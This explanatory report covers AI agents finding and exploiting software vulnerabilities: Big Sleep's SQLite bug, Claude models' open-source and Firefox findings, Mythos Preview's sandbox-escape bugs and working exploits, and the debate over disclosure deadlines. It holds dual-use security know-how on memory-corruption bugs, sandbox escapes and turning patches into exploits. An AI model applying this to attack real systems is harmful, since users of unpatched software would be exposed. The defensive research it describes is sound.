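# AI Discovery of Software Vulnerabilities: Whether It Favours Attackers or Defenders, and Why Agents Need Fast Tests of Their Own Work

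## Software vulnerabilities and the contest between attackers and defenders

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to do something the program should not allow, such as reading another person's files or taking control of the computer. Any moderately complex program has some. Attackers search for these flaws to break in, while maintainers and the researchers who help them try to find and fix the same flaws first. For decades, both sides depended on scarce experts, with help from automatic testing tools.

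That changed in 2026. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, most of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reported that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. In November, Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year. Anthropic and Google both sell AI models. The models usually do this work as agents, running in a loop in which they use tools and read the results before taking the next step. Attackers can use agents to search the same code, so it is not obvious which side gains more.

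### Memory-corruption bugs

Many of the flaws that AI has found are memory-corruption bugs. A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory, each set aside for one purpose. A memory-corruption bug lets the program read or write memory it should not. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Memory Safety* (2023), a report to the US government's cybersecurity agency, divides these errors into access in the wrong place and at the wrong time.

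Gaynor's *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* explains memory unsafety with the example of an online service that stores its users' to-do lists side by side in memory. If a user with a ten-item list asks to change item eleven, the program should refuse. If it doesn't, it changes the neighbouring list, which belongs to someone else. This is called a buffer overflow because the program has written past the end of a buffer, which is a block of memory of limited size.

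When the user deletes the list, the program gives up ("frees") that memory, and another user's new list may take its place. If the program has kept the old address and later uses it to look up the first item of the deleted list, an error called a use after free, it will fetch the other user's item. MITRE, the non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists "dangling pointer" as a name for the leftover address.

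In a real program, the neighbouring memory may hold the location of the next instructions to run. An attacker who can overwrite that location can sometimes take over the whole program.

Programs written in C and C++ have these bugs because the two languages leave the checking to the programmer. CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a university textbook chapter, describes a C program that reserves room for four characters and then reaches beyond them without causing C to raise an error. The programmer must also free each block of memory by hand at the right moment, and in a large program there are many places to get this wrong. McCamant's *Memory Safety Introduction* attributes the missing checks to speed, simplicity and history. Developers have generally written browsers, office software and operating systems in these languages, also for speed.

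Java and Python make the checks while the program runs, which slows it down. Rust, a newer language, does much of the checking before the program runs, so it stays fast. But rewriting old code is expensive, and CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* points out that using a safe language for one part of a product does not protect against unsafe code in the libraries the product relies on.

The advisory committee put memory corruption at about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft and Google, but warned that the share might differ among flaws that attackers actually exploit. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks three kinds of website flaw highest, followed by missing permission checks. Writing outside a block of memory is fifth, down from second a year earlier. But the ranking links that weakness to 12 flaws known to have been used in attacks, compared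 with 7 for the website flaw in first place.

### Crashes, vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

News reports often confuse these four terms. A crash is a program stopping when it should not. Some crashes are of little use to an attacker. Silvanovich gives the example of a program that follows an empty address and halts, and thinks a vendor can reasonably leave such bugs unfixed in many circumstances. A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could gain something from it, and many vulnerabilities never cause a crash.

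A proof of concept is an input that triggers the bug, proving the bug is real. It is often just a file that crashes the program that opens it. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability to gain control, data or privileges.

Turning a proof of concept into an exploit can take a great deal of work. Project Zero (2019) says that almost all of its proofs of concept would need substantial further research before anyone could use them in an attack. One reason is that modern systems have defences against memory errors, such as randomising where a program's code and data sit in memory, and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get past them.

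*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) scored AI models on both proofs of concept and exploits, so it needed a precise distinction between them. In its browser tests, a proof of concept counted if it crashed the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. An exploit had to read a secret from a file that the program's own barriers should have blocked it from reading.

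### How machines confirm a bug

A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. It can run continuously and needs little information about what the program is for. However, it can miss memory errors, because they do not always cause a visible failure. The program may overwrite a neighbouring block of memory and keep running.

Developers therefore combine fuzzers with sanitizers, which are extra checks built into a test copy of the program. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, reports a bad memory access when it happens, even if it wouldn't have crashed the program. CISA says such tools can detect many memory errors but not all, and they can only catch errors in code that the tests run. A test harness, a program that runs a piece of work automatically and reports whether it did what it should, can then show within moments whether an input causes a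 crash or a sanitizer report.

Logic errors are harder to detect. Suppose an online shop lets any customer open any other customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The software does exactly what its code specifies, without a crash or memory error. To recognise the flaw, a checker needs a rule for who may see which invoice, and perhaps nobody wrote one down.

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because it is the kind of flaw best suited to machine checking. They still had the model criticise and rank the crashes and remove duplicates, and then human researchers validated each vulnerability before reporting it. Their count of 500 comes from memory corruption flaws, so it is weak evidence about how well AI finds logic errors.

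### Two chains of work

Finding a flaw does not by itself harm or protect anyone. An attacker must also build an exploit and reach a target, which includes locating systems that run the vulnerable software, delivering the exploit to them and avoiding detection. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-step model of an attack, in which finding flaws and preparing exploits both belong to the second step, after scouting the victim. The attacker must then get in, install malicious software, control it remotely and do the intended damage.

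Defenders have to complete five steps: find the flaw, triage it, write a fix, release the fix and get it installed. Triage means deciding whether a reported bug is real, how severe it is and who should fix it. In open-source projects, triage is done by the maintainers, the people responsible for the software, who are often unpaid volunteers. Project Zero has seen first attempts at a fix that were incomplete or that introduced a new vulnerability.

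Release and installation may involve several organisations. When a chip maker repairs its driver, the phone maker has to build the repair into an update, and then the phone's owner has to install it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay between the chip maker's repair and the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap", and argues that for the owner the flaw remains unfixed until the update is on the phone. Defenders can use stopgaps, such as switching off the affected feature while they work on a repair.

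A vulnerability is a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know about it. Once someone has disclosed or patched it, it becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every system that has not had the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems that need it. WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had published the relevant fix. During the patch gap, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Project Zero therefore regards a public change to source code as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if the developers do not label it as a security fix.

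### CVEs and severity ratings

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose number lets people refer to the same flaw. Severity ratings usually run from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a database that adds details to these entries, and it can no longer keep up. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST worked through almost 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but a backlog remained. Since April 15, 2026, it has prioritised entries that meet certain criteria, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organisation has already supplied one. A "high-severity" label may therefore come from the software's own maker. Silvanovich argues that severity concerns a bug's effect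 on users and has no bearing on whether attackers will discover it.

### Disclosure deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software has to decide whom to tell, and when. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes after an agreed time or once a fix exists. The usual limit has been 90 days. For more than a decade before Project Zero adopted this limit, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Results were much better under the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch.

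Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that turning one of its reports into a reliable attack took real skill, and that anyone with that skill could find other flaws anyway. It also had evidence that attackers were already finding many of the same bugs, so keeping them secret for a long time was dangerous too. AI strengthens the second argument but weakens the first, because building an exploit now takes less expertise.

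Until November 13, 2026, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a bug, and if they met the deadline, it withheld the details for another 30 days while users installed the fix. It now publishes the details 90 days after reporting the bug, regardless of whether or when the vendor releases a fix. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero dropped the extra month because attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy". The shorter limits are being phased in because vendors objected to an abrupt change. They feared it would expose users to unfixed flaws and lead staff to fix bugs that had a deadline before more serious ones that didn't.

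Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a sharper cut. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, the limit will be 30 days if they are high or critical in severity and 45 days otherwise. The company argues that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. Both policies usually set a seven-day limit for flaws already under attack.

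Deadlines put pressure on maintainers as well as vendors. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic therefore commits to agreeing on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed its 90-day limit without being published, and gave those maintainers another 30 days.

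### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can do harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent it, given the tools both have. In software, it depends on how much time and money each side needs to complete its chain of steps. A new tool shifts the balance when it shortens one side's chain more than the other's. Automatic updating, for example, speeds up the installation of fixes but does little to help attackers.

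An AI model that reads code well can speed up several steps for both attackers and defenders, and the result depends on which steps stay slow. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers need 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit and a company needs 35 days to install the fix on all its machines, so its slowest machines are exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to 1 day, the exposure grows to 34 days. AI might also let the maintainers write the fix in 2 days instead of 20. This helps because it leaves less time for someone else to find the flaw before the fix is out, but it doesn't shorten the 34 days, because exploit work and installation both start when the fix is published. To get back to 5 days, the company would have to finish installing within 6.

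A count of bugs found, such as the several hundred in Firefox, doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because finding bugs is a step in both attack and defence. If defenders find five hundred flaws, all of them might get fixed on users' machines, or the reports might wait for triage while attackers with a similar model find the same flaws. Guo and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2025, expected attackers to gain more in the short term because AI was already helping to find vulnerabilities and they knew of no work on using it to get fixes deployed.

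## Bugs found in long-tested open-source libraries

A library is code that other programs reuse, so a flaw in a popular one can affect thousands of products. Developers have run fuzzers on many popular open-source libraries for years and have removed a lot of the easier bugs. When an AI agent finds a serious flaw in such a library, the older tools have usually missed it.

### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero built an agent called Big Sleep to look for vulnerabilities. Its first real find, in October 2024, was a memory-corruption bug in SQLite, an open-source database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of this kind in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before the faulty code had reached an official release.

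The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that were still there, because attackers often exploit close relatives of flaws that someone has already fixed. In the successful run, the agent first adapted a test that came with one of the changes, but the test failed because it needed an extension that wasn't installed. The agent then wrote a database query that used a different feature, and SQLite crashed. One function had treated a special marker, the number −1, as an ordinary column number, and so could write to memory just before the start of a block. The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for, but its explanation became much clearer once it had a crash to work from.

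A single short query triggers the bug, so the team checked why fuzzers had missed it. One existing fuzzing set-up left out the relevant feature, and another tested an older version of the function that did not contain the bug. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding it. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer written for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

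Big Sleep found more flaws in 2025, including a critical one in SQLite that only attackers had known about, according to Google's *A summer of security*. The agent had help from information supplied by Google's threat intelligence staff. Google would not explain how it had stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent contributed. Google also announced 20 flaws in open-source software, including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. Their potential impact ranged from low to high.

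Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and another Google tool now check changes to the Chrome browser's code every 24 hours, and that in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. These checks help only defenders, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that developers remove before release.

### The 500 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6

Big Sleep's makers had given it a starting point and specialised tools. In a February 2026 study, Carlini and colleagues tested what a newer model could do without such help. They put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. The model had ordinary utilities, fuzzers and debuggers (programs for inspecting other programs as they run), but no special instructions for using them and no custom software to guide its search.

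Anthropic's security researchers validated the model's first memory-corruption findings and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers. Either an Anthropic researcher or an outside one checked each of the more than 500 flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*.

This checking makes it unlikely that many of the 500 were imaginary. But Carlini and colleagues did not report how many candidates the reviewers rejected or what the search cost, so the figure does not give a success rate. Most of the flaws were still private. They chose three that maintainers had already patched to describe in the study, to show what the model could do that other tools could not.

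The first was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript documents. Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but found nothing significant. It then searched the project's change history and found an old security fix. After working out what the fix had corrected, it looked for other calls to the same function, found one that still had the problem, and made a file that crashed Ghostscript. Big Sleep's makers had set it up to search in much the same way, but Opus 4.6 chose this method after the first two had failed.

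The second bug was in OpenSC, a tool for working with smart cards. Again, fuzzing and a first reading of the code failed to find it. The model then searched for calls to functions that often cause trouble. It found several calls in a row to a C function that joins pieces of text without checking that the result will fit, so the combined text could overflow its buffer. Fuzzers had seldom tested this line because an input has to meet many conditions to reach it, but the model identified it as worth checking by reading the code.

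The third flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Its code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. GIF compression builds a table of sequences that have already appeared and replaces repeats with short codes. The table has a fixed size, and when it is full the compressor inserts a special "clear" code and starts again. The model found that an image could fill the table in a way that made the output larger than the input, which overflowed the buffer. It wrote a proof of concept to confirm this.

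Testers often measure their work by coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that have run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at its decision points, such as the yes and no of a check, that have occurred. Carlini and colleagues point out that tests could reach 100% on both measures and still miss the CGIF flaw, because the overflow depends on how the output adds up over a whole sequence of operations. For example, a large image with many repeats could fill the table, so that the code for clearing it runs, but compress so well that the output still fits in the buffer. Many fuzzers use coverage to decide which inputs to develop further, so after such a test, coverage would do little to direct them back to the same code. Google Project Zero also found coverage a poor guide to the SQLite bug.

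Fuzzers are still useful despite these examples. Google finds them especially effective for Chrome bugs that arise from seemingly unrelated operations in distant parts of the code.

### What other developers found

Anthropic chose its own examples and sells the model, so it matters whether others have had similar results. AISLE, a security start-up, had them before Anthropic's study came out. On January 27, 2026, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced twelve vulnerabilities previously unknown to them. AISLE said its AI system had found all twelve, in a statement quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). AISLE also claimed credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. This is stronger evidence than a company's private total, because OpenSSL's maintainers had accepted the flaws as real. Fort,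 AISLE's founder, writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that some of the flaws were more than 25 years old. Fort also says that the system uses models from several developers and that Anthropic's did not consistently do best.

Google built a separate system around its Gemini models in early 2026 to search all of Chrome for flaws. One flaw it found had been in the code for more than 13 years. The flaw could have let an attacker who had taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer. Two Chrome releases that summer fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. That count covers all the security bugs fixed, regardless of how they were found.

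The number of bugs a company reports depends heavily on what it counts. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported that the company's security agent had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days, producing 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. The agent assigned these ratings itself, and a finding is not yet a confirmed vulnerability. OpenAI's work on open-source projects had led to 14 CVEs, two of which someone else had also reported.

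By June, OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old use-after-free bug in the core of the OpenBSD operating system. They had also found five exploitable bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and more than ten in Safari's equivalent, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported two more V8 flaws in August, and Google confirmed and fixed at least one of them. The same announcement reported over 400 serious flaws in the core of an unnamed operating system. Outsiders could not check that figure because OpenAI was still disclosing the flaws privately.

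Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. Some agents look for suspicious code, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to build an input that triggers the bug. Microsoft credited MDASH with helping its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. One was a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. The bug spanned six files, and the best evidence for it was another place in the code that handled the memory correctly.

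Windows is not open source, so Microsoft's results suggest that the models can find flaws in code they did not see in training. Microsoft tested this more directly with an unpublished sample driver containing 21 planted vulnerabilities, and MDASH found all of them without a false alarm. It also found 96% of 28 old flaws in one Windows component and all 7 in another. The results on old flaws are harder to interpret because Microsoft designed the agents partly by studying past CVEs and their fixes. The company says these results don't predict how many future bugs MDASH will find.

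AI-assisted vulnerability discovery also extends well beyond Anthropic. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported an independent count by the security firm VulnCheck, which attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026.

It is harder to say whose model is best. Several companies quote scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a system is given descriptions of 1,507 known vulnerabilities and must produce an input that triggers each one. Microsoft reported 88.45% for MDASH, which used generally available models. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. But because the flaws are described in advance, CyberGym does not measure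 the ability to find unknown ones. The scores are also so close to the maximum that the test may no longer separate the best models, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave it to selected companies to secure their own software and also used it for a much larger scan of open-source projects. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, but called the common belief that it was better at this than other models "just not true". He also objected that Anthropic had not released the details needed to check its figures.

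The main evidence for this view came from AISLE. In April, Schneier's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* argued that AISLE had replicated Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models. Schneier accepted that the newest models wrote effective exploits without human help and could find more complex flaws, but thought that finding bugs to fix them needed less skill. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, cites LinkedIn in saying that Schneier apparently advises AISLE.

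Fort tested eight models for AISLE on two flaws that Anthropic had publicised. One was a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The other was a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. Fort gave each model only the relevant code, with some context, and asked it to look for security problems. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That model cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though Fort's prompt included a hint about which number comparisons to examine.

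This shows that cheap models can recognise a serious flaw in a snippet that someone has already picked out. Finding the flaw in a whole codebase also requires the model to avoid flagging sound code. After a reader raised this problem, Fort also tested models on the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Of the six models in the published results, three called the repaired code vulnerable every time, and only one was right every time.

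False alarms matter much more in a large search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 5 of which contain a serious flaw (the numbers are invented). A model that flags all 5 but also wrongly flags one in ten of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Someone who gives the model only one of the 5 flawed functions won't see any of these false alarms.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much it mattered which code a model was given. It gave five models either the whole file containing one of the two flaws or just the flawed function. Each model had eight attempts at each task. The table counts the attempts in which the three leading commercial models gave the known flaw as their main finding and were at least partly right about it.

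| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Only one of these 96 attempts earned Semgrep's top mark for a complete explanation. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6, also did badly on whole files, though Qwen came closest of the five models on the OpenBSD file. Even the whole-file test was easier than a real search, because Semgrep had already chosen the right file.

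So AISLE's experiment does not support Schneier's claim that it replicated what Mythos Preview had done. But Semgrep's test does not prove that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, because it used a simple prompt and eight attempts, and a real search can make many more. Semgrep notes that a cheap model might be worth running ten times if it costs a tenth as much. Semgrep also got better results when conventional software first picked out suspicious code for the models. In a later experiment, AISLE found the FreeBSD flaw again with cheap models, using a system that narrowed the search in a similar way, but it did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw.

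AISLE and Microsoft both conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model. Both offer such systems to customers, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Google's practice gives it some support. Although Google makes its own leading models, it adapted its search for bugs in Chrome to use open-weight models too, because different models have different strengths.

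The security company XBOW compared Mythos Preview with other models more directly. The essay quotes its conclusion that the model was "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates", especially when it had the source code. Mythos Preview clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 when both worked from the code alone, but GPT-5.5 was much cheaper, and XBOW thought it was probably the better choice for most purposes. The test was XBOW's own, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of how it worked.

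Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

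Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI systems had already examined. In a reply to the essay, Fort said that AISLE later found six more that received CVEs. Mythos Preview had therefore missed real flaws, but it is hard to say which searched better without knowing how much computing power each scan used.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its lead in finding flaws was uncertain. The evidence supports that view better than it supports Schneier's flat denial. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery probably came from judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms. Writing exploits helps it avoid false alarms, because a working exploit is strong evidence that a suspected flaw is real.

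## Firefox: from 22 vulnerabilities to several hundred

Anthropic and Mozilla have tested how well AI can find and exploit flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's open-source web browser. A browser runs code from any website its user opens, so a flaw in it can expose the user to attackers. Mozilla has reviewed and fuzzed Firefox heavily for many years, which makes it a harder target than most of the libraries where AI had found flaws before.

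### The first 22 vulnerabilities

By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could do almost every task in CyberGym, and Anthropic wanted a harder test. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the one they built from old Firefox CVEs, in which the model had to reproduce the flaws in old versions of the browser. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the team could not tell how much of this was skill. They then asked it to look for unreported flaws in the current version.

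Anthropic's researchers began with the JavaScript engine, the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, because it handles untrusted code and they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. After twenty minutes, Opus 4.6 reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher confirmed it in a virtual machine running the latest Firefox, and two more then checked it. The team sent Mozilla a description and a patch that the model had written. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

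The team then searched other parts of the browser. In two weeks, it scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs and rated 14 of the flaws high-severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. Firefox 148 fixed all 22 flaws.

The remaining 90 reports were about other bugs, most of which Mozilla has also fixed, according to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. So about one report in five described a vulnerability. Some of the other bugs were assertion failures, in which a program stops itself because something its developers assumed turns out to be false. Fuzzers often find those too, but the model also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had not. Mozilla did not say how many, so this is only weak evidence that AI can find flaws that are harder to check by machine.

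### Why Mozilla trusted the reports

Mozilla had reason to be wary of AI-written security reports, which open-source projects had mostly known as a nuisance until a few months earlier. Anyone could use a model to write a plausible report in moments, and a maintainer might then need hours to find out that it was wrong.

Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they trusted its reports because they came with minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. A minimal test case is an input cut down until it contains little beyond what triggers the bug. An engineer can run it, watch Firefox fail and start looking for the cause without having to trust the model's explanation. A candidate patch suggests where the cause might lie, which helps even if nobody uses the patch. Mozilla wrote its own fixes for the 22 vulnerabilities and began adding fixes to the code within hours of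 the first reports.

After discussing the first few bugs, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without validating each crash or being sure that it mattered for security. Three people at Anthropic had been checking one bug while the model found fifty more, so validation was holding up the work. Maintainers complain about floods of bad reports, but Mozilla could run these test cases itself, and its engineers knew the code much better than Anthropic's did, so they could better judge which crashes were dangerous.

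The arrangement suits a project with enough staff to do the triage. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out that Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects, which often have small teams and little security expertise.

### 271 more in Firefox 150

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Its early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which read risky code and pointed out possible flaws, had produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the new system could write and run test cases, and so discard suspected flaws that it failed to reproduce. Brian Grinstead, a senior Mozilla engineer, said there were "almost no false positives" among the bugs it found, as quoted in TechRadar's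 *Mozilla says Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other AI models helped it identify*.

The first experiments used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so a malicious site that takes over its process still can't do much to the rest of the computer. A more privileged "parent" process does what websites may not do directly. To take over Firefox completely, an attacker generally needs one bug to gain control inside the sandbox and another to escape it.

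Bugs of the second kind are very hard to find by fuzzing. Mozilla's system could skip the first step by altering the code inside the sandbox, as an attacker who had already taken control of it might. It then had to show that the altered process could harm the parent process.

When this worked, Mozilla ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each searching one file. It also connected the search to its usual process for handling security bugs, which removes duplicates, assigns bugs to engineers and tracks each fix until release. Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), from Mozilla's browser security team, reported dozens more vulnerabilities found after Anthropic's first batch.

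Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview in the same system. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla's chart of security fixes shows how unusual that month was.

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Each month of 2025 | roughly 20 to 30 |
| February and March 2026 | roughly 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |

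Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423 bugs. Mozilla found another 111 itself, split about equally between bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview also found the remaining 271, so it accounts for roughly 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to the new model. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for using them, and the two arrived close together. It says switching to a better model improved every stage of the work, from spotting a possible bug to building the test case and explaining the danger. But it did not report what Opus 4.6 would have found with the finished system and the same amount of computing, so the Firefox figures don't settle the dispute over whether Mythos Preview is much better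 than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

### How serious the 271 were

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla rated none as critical, but it reserves that label for flaws that are already public or in use by attackers, so the lack of critical ratings is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were.

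The count of 180 high-severity bugs is larger than the number of practical ways to take over Firefox, because Mozilla does not usually build an exploit to find out whether a bug is usable. It gives a high rating to bugs with certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer, and assumes that someone could exploit any of them with enough effort. This leaves more time to find and fix bugs, and keeps Mozilla from dismissing one that later turns out to be dangerous.

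Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix. Because of the interest in this work, it published twelve early. One bug had been in Firefox for 20 years, in the code for XSLT, a language for converting documents from one format to another. The program looked up an entry in a table and kept its address. If a second lookup started before the first had finished, the program could rebuild the table elsewhere in memory and free the old one. The first lookup would then keep using its old address for the entry.

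Another bug was in how Firefox handled tables on web pages. A table cell can span several rows, and Firefox limited how many because it stored the number in a field that could hold at most 65,535. A special value meaning "all the remaining rows" bypassed this limit, so using it in a table with more than 65,535 rows made the number overflow. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years even though the test case was extremely small, presumably because they seldom produced both the special value and such a long table.

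Several of the twelve were sandbox escapes. In one, a process inside the sandbox could send the parent process any image to use as wallpaper. The parent would decode the image, so an attacker who also knew of a flaw in the image decoder could use it to attack the parent. To find the problem, the model had to work out that the parent was trusting input it shouldn't, because there was no faulty memory access to detect.

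The logs also showed Mozilla that the model had often tried, and always failed, to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects get their default behaviour. Outside researchers had escaped this way several times in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by making the prototypes in the parent process unchangeable instead of repairing each case. That change blocks the whole class of attack, including versions nobody has thought of yet, however good models become at finding single bugs.

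### From two exploits to 181

In the March study, Ben Asher and colleagues also tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs they had sent to Mozilla. An exploit counted only if it could read and write a file on the target computer, as a real attacker might. The team ran the test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. Those exploits worked only in a test setting that lacked some of a modern browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox. In an ordinary copy of Firefox, those defences would have contained them.

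The team concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gave defenders the advantage. Finding a bug also cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, or less. The argument has some force, because if AI makes bugs cheap to find but leaves them expensive to exploit, it saves defenders more of their work than it saves attackers. But the team expected the gap to close soon and urged developers to use the time they had.

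Defenders had about a month before Anthropic reported, in April, that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits on the same kind of test. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports in the first round, so the 181 presumably include many exploits for the same bugs. The number is better evidence of how reliably the model succeeds than of how many Firefox bugs an attacker could use. Even so, the increase from two successes is very large, and the March argument's premise that the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them no longer held.

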